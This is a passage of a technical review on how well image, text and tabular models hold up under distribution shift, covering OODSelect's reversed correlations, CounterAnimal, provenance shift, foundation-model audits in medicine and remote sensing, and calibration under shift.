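The clearest result came from models that classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The team trained 1,800 models on four X-ray collections and tested them on a fifth from a single institution. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. Adding the remaining 16,433 images, less than a quarter of the total, was enough to make the overall correlation strongly positive.

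The paper's full table of results gives a weaker correlation of −0.46 for the subset of 55,000. It also compares OODSelect with random subsets and with the images that the models most often misclassified:

| X-rays selected | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
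| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The random subsets show that small samples alone don't reverse the trend. The comparison with difficult images is less conclusive. Salaudeen's team describes the correlation for these images as close to zero, but on the X-rays it ranges from −0.44 to 0.85 depending on subset size. The zero correlation in the smallest subsets probably reflects images that every model got wrong, since accuracy then doesn't vary and can't correlate with anything. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the reversal in some smaller subsets, but it can't explain the result at 30,000 images, where the correlation is −0.99 for OODSelect and 0.26 for the most difficult images.

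Two other checks support the X-ray result. The reversal remained when the team selected images using some architecture families and tested others, such as ResNets and vision transformers, though the strength of the correlation changed. The team also tried selecting the images least like the training data, measured by CLIP's image vectors. Across the datasets, this often gave positive correlations and never produced the reversals that OODSelect found, so OODSelect's examples aren't simply those least like the training data.

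The size of the reversed subset varied greatly between datasets. The next table gives the largest subset for which the team reports a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. It also gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| Shifted data | Correlation, all examples | Reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
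|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from another source) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (new camera trap) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
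| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen's team concludes that outliers don't explain the results, and the two correlation measures agree for the X-rays and comments. But for Camelyon17's hospital 5 and for PACS, the rank correlation is positive on the subset, so the reversal there may come from a minority of models with unusually low or high accuracy. At hospital 5, both measures are clearly negative for a smaller subset of 15,000 patches, about a tenth of the total.

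Overall correlations on Camelyon17 are high, but Miller and colleagues found a poor fit, possibly because they tested a different collection of models. A few very weak models can produce a high correlation even if the strong models are scattered, and at hospital 5 the rank correlation over all patches was only 0.48.

### Does a reversed subset prove a spurious cue?

OODSelect chooses examples because they produce a negative correlation, so that correlation alone isn't evidence of a spurious cue. The result on held-out models shows that more accurate models systematically fail on these images, but not why. At least two possible explanations involve no shortcut.

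Wrong labels are one possible explanation. Suppose a task has two classes, every image in a subset has the wrong label, and each model recognises these patients' true condition as often as it does in general. A model that is right about 70% of patients will score 30% on the subset, and a model that is right about 90% will score only 10%, so the better model appears worse. The team argues that label noise would make examples generally difficult and so give a correlation near zero. That need not be true with two classes, because a model that recognises the true condition always disagrees with a wrong label.

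The other is a difference in labelling rules, such as the X-ray collections' different annotation guidelines. If one hospital labels a faint abnormality as a finding and another doesn't, a model that learns the first hospital's rule more precisely will make more errors on borderline images from the second.

Mislabelled and borderline images could contribute to the reversal, but neither seems enough to explain it in a subset that contains most of the X-rays. The team ruled out the simpler explanation that OODSelect had mostly picked images of one class. About 39% of the selected X-rays had no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set.

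They also found that the selected patients differed from the others in sex, race, the presence of support devices, and a category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining around the lungs), whose share was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. These differences suggest where to look for a cause, but they don't identify a feature that misled the models. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than chance would predict, but this is weak evidence for a spurious cue. The method applied the same objective to the same matrix each time, so it would also tend to select the same mislabelled images repeatedly.

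The team tried to describe the subsets automatically, but the results were inconclusive. Language and image models generated plausible descriptions for the camera-trap photos, such as frost, motion blur and glare. But for VLCS, whose classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, one description was "x-ray or radiographic". The team acknowledges that the descriptions were unreliable.

OODSelect holds back some models for the final test but uses the same images throughout, so it doesn't establish that the reversal would recur among new patients with similar characteristics. For stronger evidence, researchers would need to test whether the more accurate models still do worse on new images, either X-rays from such patients or existing X-rays with the suspected cue altered.

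The size of the harm is also uncertain. A correlation of −0.9 means that accuracy on the subset falls consistently as ID accuracy rises, but the fall could be one percentage point or twenty. Whatever causes the fall, a hospital that chose its model by overall accuracy could unknowingly choose a worse one for a large group of its patients. The team makes the same point in reply to the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds on average, arguing that it may still harm the people for whom it fails.

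### Zero-shot models on the reversed subsets

The team also tested zero-shot vision-language models on the selected subsets and did not find the reversal. The lowest correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples was still positive for each dataset: 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The zero-shot models were not trained specifically on either set of images, so the "ID" set was not in-distribution for them. Alternatively, their pretraining data may have included these public datasets, making both sets in-distribution. Either way, the comparison doesn't measure how such a model performs outside its own training distribution. Shi's team identified the same problem with using ImageNet as CLIP's reference test.

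OODSelect found examples that mislead models trained on a particular in-distribution set. A model trained on different data may have learned different shortcuts, and finding those requires a test built around that model's own mistakes.

### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built such a test for CLIP, called CounterAnimal, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. For each of many animal classes, they collected 300 to 800 recent photos from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They removed unclear or mislabelled photos by hand and labelled the background of each remaining photo as snow, grass, water or another category.

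They then ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-400M on every class and kept the classes where its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these classes, they put photos with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and photos with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The final test has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

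The team chose the backgrounds to produce large drops for this model, so the model's own results prove little. Every other CLIP model they tested also lost accuracy on the hard group, which is the more important finding. ImageNet models lost accuracy too, but often less. A ResNet-50 fell from 81.4% to 66.1%, and ConvNeXt-L, the best of them, from 89.1% to 81.5%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. But comparing only the drops in accuracy can mislead, because more accurate models tend to have smaller drops. The last column below corrects for this with a line fitted on the logit scale to their 15 ImageNet models (slope 1.15, intercept −0.95), with accuracy on the easy group on the horizontal axis.

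| CLIP model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Height above ImageNet line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | −9.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | +1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | −1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | −3.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | −2.9 |
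| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | −4.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | −1.6 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | −1.5 |

By this measure, most CLIP models do slightly worse than ImageNet models with the same accuracy on the easy images, and one does slightly better. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is four points below the line on CounterAnimal, whereas it was 38 points above the line on the average of five ImageNet-based shifted tests.

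Larger models and higher-quality data both reduced the drop. Among models pretrained on LAION-2B, it shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Filtered datasets such as DataComp produced smaller drops than LAION-2B. Adding more data of the same kind made little difference, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that dataset size doesn't determine robustness.

Wang's team reports that its conclusions also hold for effective robustness. The heights above the ImageNet line support this less clearly, because the largest LAION-2B model is only 0.4 points closer to the line than the ViT-B/16. Larger models are clearly more accurate on the unusual backgrounds, but most of that gain comes with higher accuracy on the usual ones.

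The team also tested whether CLIP's contrastive loss keeps the model from relying on a spurious cue. They fine-tuned CLIP on nine object classes, each shown on a particular background colour in 80% of the training images, then tested it with the colours changed. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss made the model no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the background colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly found that pretraining doesn't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data.

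Later papers question how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applies a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. For two strong CLIP models, the gap between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points, which suggests that something other than the background causes at least part of it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the lost accuracy to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species. For example, a vulture in a tree may differ from one in the sky in posture and distance as well as in background.

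Some evidence favours CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) measures how well models separate images of a class from images that contain only a misleading cue. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, and larger CLIP models did better. But CLIP was much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with text that appears in images. Whether CLIP seems more or less robust than a standard classifier therefore depends on the kind of failure a test targets.

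### A strong line from models that don't work

A high correlation can also arise because many of the models have failed completely. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) found this in *Data Curation Matters*, where the task was to predict whether working adults in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, with training and test data from different states. They converted each person's row in a data table into text, used a language model to turn the text into a vector, and trained ordinary classifiers on these vectors.

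The team compared classifiers with the same settings on the original tables and on the vectors, covering 4,615 configurations in all. Some classifiers that worked on the tables collapsed on the vectors, giving every person the same answer. A collapsed model's accuracy on any test is the share of people for whom that answer is right.

Mattioli and colleagues report that collapsed models can inflate the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Suppose 100 working models average 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy. Both accuracies have a standard deviation of two points and are uncorrelated, so R² is about zero. Adding 100 collapsed models that all score 60% ID and 55% OOD raises R² to about 0.96, because a line through the two clusters accounts for most of the variation. ID accuracy still doesn't help identify which of the working models have higher OOD accuracy.

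Plotting the points would show the two clusters, and counting how often each model gives each answer would identify the collapsed models without labels. These checks also matter for agreement-based methods, because two models that have collapsed to the same answer agree on every input.

### When the source of the data predicts the label

Medical datasets often combine records from several places, and the condition of interest may be more common in some than in others. A model can then learn to recognise where a record came from and use that as evidence for the label. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call a change in the relation between source and label "provenance shift". For example, one hospital might contribute notes selected because they mention drug abuse, then later supply ordinary notes in which such mentions are much rarer.

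The team measured the relation between source and label with

log α = log₁₀ [P(positive label | source 1) / P(positive label | source 0)].

They trained text classifiers with log α = −0.6, which makes a positive label about four times as common in source 0 as in the other source. If each source supplies the same number of records and half of all labels are positive, the positive rates are 80% and 20%. They then tested the classifiers with log α between −1 and 1. At 0.6 the two rates swap, so a model that relies on the source to predict the label makes more errors.

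Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. Across five training runs with different seeds, ID worst-group accuracy didn't predict OOD worst-group accuracy on any of the three main datasets. Five runs are too few to rule out a trend across a broader range of models, but they show that models with similar ID results can perform very differently under shift.

The strength of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy much better. For a fixed model, this accuracy fell almost linearly as log α moved away from its training value, with R² between 0.86 and 0.97. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model at several values of α before deployment, then monitoring α in the incoming data to estimate the model's performance. The testing needs only existing labelled data, but calculating α for new records requires their labels.

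Stopping training at a better point didn't solve the problem, even when the team used the shifted data to choose that point. Removing records until source and label were unrelated worked better. In the reversed test, it raised worst-group accuracy from 83% to 87% for drug abuse in clinical notes, from 37% to 47% for predicting patient deaths, and from 51% to 61% for hate speech. Most of the more complex methods helped less, although balancing the data this way means discarding many records when there are many sources and some contribute only a few cases.

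## Evidence from medicine, satellite imagery and other fields of use

People choosing a foundation model for a new hospital or satellite usually start with its score on a standard test. If ID and OOD accuracy follow a line, the model with the highest score should be the best choice for the new setting. Several groups checked this in 2026 by running many foundation models on data from other laboratories, sensors and populations. Most reported drops in performance and changes in rank without fitting a line, so their results provide little evidence about effective robustness. They are more useful for testing whether a standard score helps users choose a model.

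### White blood cells from four collections

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 encoders on images of single white blood cells. Some encoders were pretrained on blood cells, some on tissue slides and the rest on general images. The researchers trained a linear probe for each encoder on the Acevedo dataset and tested it on three other datasets that differed in microscope, stain and laboratory.

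Each probe had to distinguish five cell types. For each type, precision P is the share of cells labeled as that type that belong to it, and recall R is the share of the type's cells that the model labels correctly. F1 is 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the five F1 scores, so rare types count as much as common ones. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the encoders.

| Encoder | Acevedo (ID) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin | Rank on MLL23 |
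|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino (blood cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 | 1 |
| DinoBloom-S (blood cells) | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 | 2 |
| DINOv2-B (general) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 3 |
| DinoBloom-L (blood cells) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 | 10 |
| Phikon (tissue slides) | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 | 14 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (general) | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 | 15 |

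All 15 encoders scored between 0.980 and 0.997 on held-out Acevedo images. Sharma and Tapadiva report that the encoders lost 34% to 72% of their macro-F1 on the other collections. On individual collections, the losses ranged from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for a small DINOv2 model on Raabin.

DinoBloom-L had the highest ID score. It was also the best encoder on Matek, but it came tenth on MLL23, where its macro-F1 was 15 points below RedDino's. Part of this gap arose because the test used smaller images than DinoBloom's default. At the default size, DinoBloom-L improved by about seven points on a subset of MLL23, but the smaller DinoBloom-S still beat it.

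The result wasn't specific to Acevedo. When the researchers trained on each collection in turn, the encoder with the best ID score did not have the best shifted score in 8 of the 12 combinations of training and test collection. The median rank correlation between ID and shifted scores was 0.45. It rose to 0.65 when they labelled each cell by its nearest training example instead of using a linear classifier, so the ranking depends on the classifier as well as the encoder.

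A small ResNet-18 trained from scratch scored only 0.908 on Acevedo, yet it beat ten of the 15 foundation encoders on Matek. It was worse than all of them on MLL23 and Raabin.

Familiarity with the new images doesn't explain the ranking either. DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three shifted collections and left out only Acevedo, yet the model did poorly on MLL23. It can also do well on unfamiliar images. *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.89 for DinoBloom with a linear classifier on 260 cells from outside its reported pretraining data, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 for two other encoders. That task was easier, however, because it only required distinguishing leukaemic cells from healthy ones.

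In 11 encoders that Sharma and Tapadiva examined, a linear classifier could use the encoder's features to identify which collection an image came from with at least 99% accuracy. Removing the three main directions that separated the collections raised macro-F1 on the shifted data by an average of 0.063, with no loss on Acevedo. The classifiers tested on the shifted data had therefore relied partly on features tied to the equipment or laboratory.

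### Why ranks can change when a line holds

Sharma and Tapadiva also fitted a line to the ID and shifted scores and used it to calculate effective robustness. They found the results uninformative because the ID scores were too close together to give a stable line, and ranking the encoders by effective robustness gave mostly the same order as ranking them by shifted score.

This can happen even when ID and OOD accuracy follow a strong linear trend. Suppose OOD accuracy is 20 points below ID accuracy on average, and individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of three points. R² is about 0.94 for models spread evenly between 50% and 90% ID accuracy, but about 0.01 for models spread evenly between 90% and 91%, although the line and the scatter are the same.

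Now take two models with ID accuracies of 90% and 91%. The line predicts 70% and 71% under shift. The standard deviation of the difference between their scatters is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so the chance that the model with lower ID accuracy does better under shift is

Φ(−1 / 4.2) ≈ 41%.

If the ID gap were ten points, the chance would be about 1%. A line can therefore be a good guide for choosing between a weak and a strong model but nearly useless for choosing between two strong ones. The ID scores are also uncertain. With 1,000 test images, the standard error at 90% accuracy is about one point, as large as the gap between the two models.

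Changes in rank among nearly equal models are thus compatible with accuracy-on-the-line, but they aren't evidence for it. In the blood-cell audit, the range of scores is wider than it looks, because the logit scale stretches differences near 100%. If macro-F1 behaved like accuracy, moving from 0.980 to 0.997 would remove about six-sevenths of the errors, and a strong linear trend would predict a clear gain under shift. But a line fitted on the logit scale to the published scores for MLL23 has an R² of only about 0.13. However, a few images can decide the order of the top models, since each Acevedo test split has about 3,100 images and accuracies of 99.5% and 99.7% would differ by only six errors.

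Small gaps are common in other fields too. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) treated satellite encoders as equivalent if their scores differed by no more than three points. In an exploratory comparison, DINOv3 pretrained on satellite images was equivalent to DINOv3 pretrained on web images on eight of nine datasets.

### Tissue slides

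Tissue slides differ visibly between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows matched samples from the Camelyon collection in which one hospital's tissue is markedly more purple than another's. The scanner also affects how well models perform. In Aubreville's *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (2021), models trained to detect dividing cells on images from one scanner had an average F1 of 0.683 on images from that scanner and 0.325 on images from another. Those were conventional networks, but Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that foundation models are still sensitive to the scanner.

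*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) used linear probes to compare twelve pathology foundation models with two ResNets on four datasets. The metric was AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5.

One test altered the images in eleven ways. For each type of change, software searched within a set limit for the version that most increased the model's loss. The researchers then averaged AUC over a range of limits. The averages were roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, 0.6 to 0.75 for stain changes, and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation and cropping. Because the software searched for harmful changes, AUC could fall below 0.5, and the results are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary change of scanner.

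The other test grouped images with similar features and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data. Compared with a random split, average AUC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on PanNuke, which contains many tissue types. The drop on PanNuke is partly due to an inflated random-split score, since random splits of that dataset can put images from the same patient or slide in both training and test data. Removing that overlap lowers the score even if the hospital stays the same.

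The larger and mid-sized pathology models lost about 0.07 AUC on average, while ResNets and some earlier pathology models lost up to 0.36. Above about 600 million parameters, extra size had no clear benefit. Yajnik and colleagues reported drops and ranks but did not fit a line between standard and shifted AUC, so the pathology models' advantage may come partly from higher standard scores. The test also only imitates a new site, because its groups came from image features instead of real hospitals.

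The problem can go unnoticed even in a collection from many hospitals. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, has slides from more than 140 institutions, but each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out. A model that recognises the site can therefore infer the type of cancer without examining the tissue for it, much as in the provenance shifts that Tan and colleagues studied.

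### Satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 frozen encoders on satellite and aerial images. Eight were trained on such images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used untrained random filters. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy averaged over the encoders and four classification datasets.

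| Corruption | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

The team compared the encoders' ranks before and after each corruption using Kendall's τ. Sixteen encoders form 120 pairs, and τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. Between clean images and images with cloud of severity 3, τ was 0.39, so about 70% of the pairs kept their order. Under noise of the same severity, τ was 0.05, little better than chance.

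These comparisons also rank the encoders without fitting a line. Under heavy noise, the narrow range is in accuracy under shift (the vertical axis), because encoders near chance accuracy have little room to differ. The loss of rank order there is weaker evidence about the encoders than the same loss would be at 60% accuracy.

*RSPDBench* (2026) notes that the severity levels in an earlier satellite benchmark of simulated damage don't match the specifications of real sensors. Benchmarks of real shifts avoid this problem but usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner, uses real changes of region, sensor and time. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the eight satellite foundation models tested on it lost about 15% to 20% of their performance, and pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage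 over pretraining on ImageNet. This agrees with the results on simulated damage, where the two kinds of encoder were almost equally accurate on clean images and the satellite encoders did slightly worse on corrupted ones.

Even the published standard scores may be unreliable. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on satellite foundation models, which found 46 cases where papers reported accuracies more than ten points apart for the same model on the same benchmark.

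### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images have no standard training set like Acevedo to define ID data. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to decide which examples were unusual. Each example pairs a photograph with an object in it, such as a pedestrian in a street scene. A model flagged the pair as unusual if it gave the pair a low score or scored a different object higher. Examples that only one model flagged went into an easier set, and those that both flagged went into a harder one. The tested models had to say whether the object was present, so guessing is right half the time.

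| Model | Ordinary examples | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Lin and colleagues reported drops in accuracy but did not fit a line relating accuracy on the shifted sets to ordinary accuracy. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.71 for the easier set and 0.13 for the harder one. Seven of the models are within 2.4 points of each other on ordinary examples but spread over ten points on the harder set. The harder set has about 18,000 questions, so sampling error can't explain the spread.

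The selection method makes the cause less certain. As with ImageNet-A, examples counted as hard if other models failed on them, and a tiny or half-hidden object may be hard to see even if it resembles the training data. The tested models are also older, so their accuracies may not reflect current models.

The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary examples from 92.0% to 78.1%. A user should therefore test a model with the prompt they intend to use.

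### Tables of data

Tabular foundation models work with data in rows and columns, such as financial or medical records. They read labelled rows as context and predict the labels of new rows without changing their weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo et al., 2026) tested nine of these models on three tasks. The models predicted loan repayment when the share of people who repay had changed, high blood lead in children from households at a different poverty level than those in the training data, and voter turnout in the southern United States after training on other regions.

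AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, which isn't comparable with the much larger performance losses in the image studies because they were measured differently. A change only in how common each label is doesn't affect AUC, but it can make predicted probabilities wrong and a fixed cutoff for approving loans unsuitable.

Loza and colleagues conclude that the link between ID and OOD performance in older tabular models extends to foundation models. They base this on scatter plots with a diagonal for equal performance and did not fit a line. The loan task is weak evidence for a link. ID AUC ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74, and the two versions of the TabICL model had the best OOD results despite middling ID scores. The ID test had 278 rows, so even if the classes are balanced, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, nearly as large as the whole range of ID scores.

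The study also found no robustness benefit from pretraining on real tables instead of synthetic ones. That comparison is doubtful because the study groups Google's TabFM with the models trained on real data but describes TabFM's training data as synthetic.

### Calibration under shift

A model can keep much of its accuracy under shift and still become unsafe to use if its calibration gets worse. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

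ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident about every image and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.30.

For the blood-cell encoders, average ECE rose from 0.004 on Acevedo to 0.35 on the other collections, where the models were usually too confident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw class scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes and a score difference of 3, the model is 95% confident. Setting T = 3 reduces this to 73% without changing the model's answer, so its accuracy stays the same.

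Developers normally choose T using ID data. That barely helped here, because the models were already well calibrated on Acevedo and the best T was close to 1. A few labelled images from the new collection were much more useful:

| Data used to choose T | ECE on shifted images |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.351 |
| Acevedo images | 0.308 |
| 4 labelled shifted images | 0.165 |
| 16 labelled shifted images | 0.100 |
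| 32 labelled shifted images | 0.088 |
| All labelled shifted images | 0.074 |

Encoders pretrained on satellite images had the same problem. Under severity-3 cloud, their average ECE was 0.400, and temperature scaling on clean images left it at 0.403. Encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs had an average ECE of 0.241. The two groups were about equally well calibrated on clean images (0.034 and 0.038), so neither accuracy nor calibration on the standard test would have revealed the difference. Across all encoders, the calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud (τ = 0.07).

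Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features change too little when an image is corrupted, so the classifier on top stays confident even though the features have lost information about the task. The evidence is a correlation across encoders that also differ in architecture and size. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least prone to confident errors, so stable features alone don't cause these errors.

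Overconfidence undermines a common safeguard, having a person review the model's least confident predictions. As cloud and noise grew more severe, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions eventually barely improved accuracy on the rest. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that this safeguard will work. A model that is right 20% of the time and always 20% confident has an ECE of zero, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to choose which cases to check.

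### What to measure before deployment

Effective robustness compares a model with what its ID accuracy predicts. Someone deciding whether to use the model also needs to know how well it works in the new setting:

- Absolute OOD accuracy shows whether the model is good enough. RedDino was the best encoder on MLL23, but a macro-F1 of 0.704 may still be too low for a laboratory. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the movements of road users, similarly scores performance under shift separately from how well a model maintains its performance.
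- Worst-group accuracy shows which cases the average hides. On MLL23, DinoBloom-B identified only 16% of lymphocytes and called 57% of them neutrophils, while DINOv2-B identified 82%. The gap in macro-F1 between the two was only ten points. The groups to check may be patients or regions as well as classes, as the reversed chest X-ray subset showed.
- Calibration shows whether people can act on the model's confidence or use it to choose cases for review.
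- A labelled sample from the new setting is necessary to measure the other three reliably. Label-free estimates can't replace it.

The sample has to reflect how common each kind of case will be. Lymphocytes make up about 30% of white cells in normal blood, so DinoBloom-B's errors on them would affect about 25% of all white cells. In a sample where lymphocytes make up only 5%, the same error rate would affect about 4%. But a random sample may contain too few rare cells, since 200 white cells from normal blood would include only about two basophils. Labelling extra examples of rare types and then weighting each type by its real frequency solves both problems.

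Testing the candidate models on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two models label the same 400 images, and only the first is right on 40 of them and only the second is right on 20. The first is five points more accurate, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the models were instead tested on separate samples of 400 images, each with about 80% accuracy, the standard error would be about 2.8 points. The images should come from many patients or places, because hundreds of cells from two patients are little evidence of how a model will perform on another patient. Images used to choose a model or fit its temperature can't also be used for an unbiased check of the result, so the deployer needs to set aside other labelled images for that.
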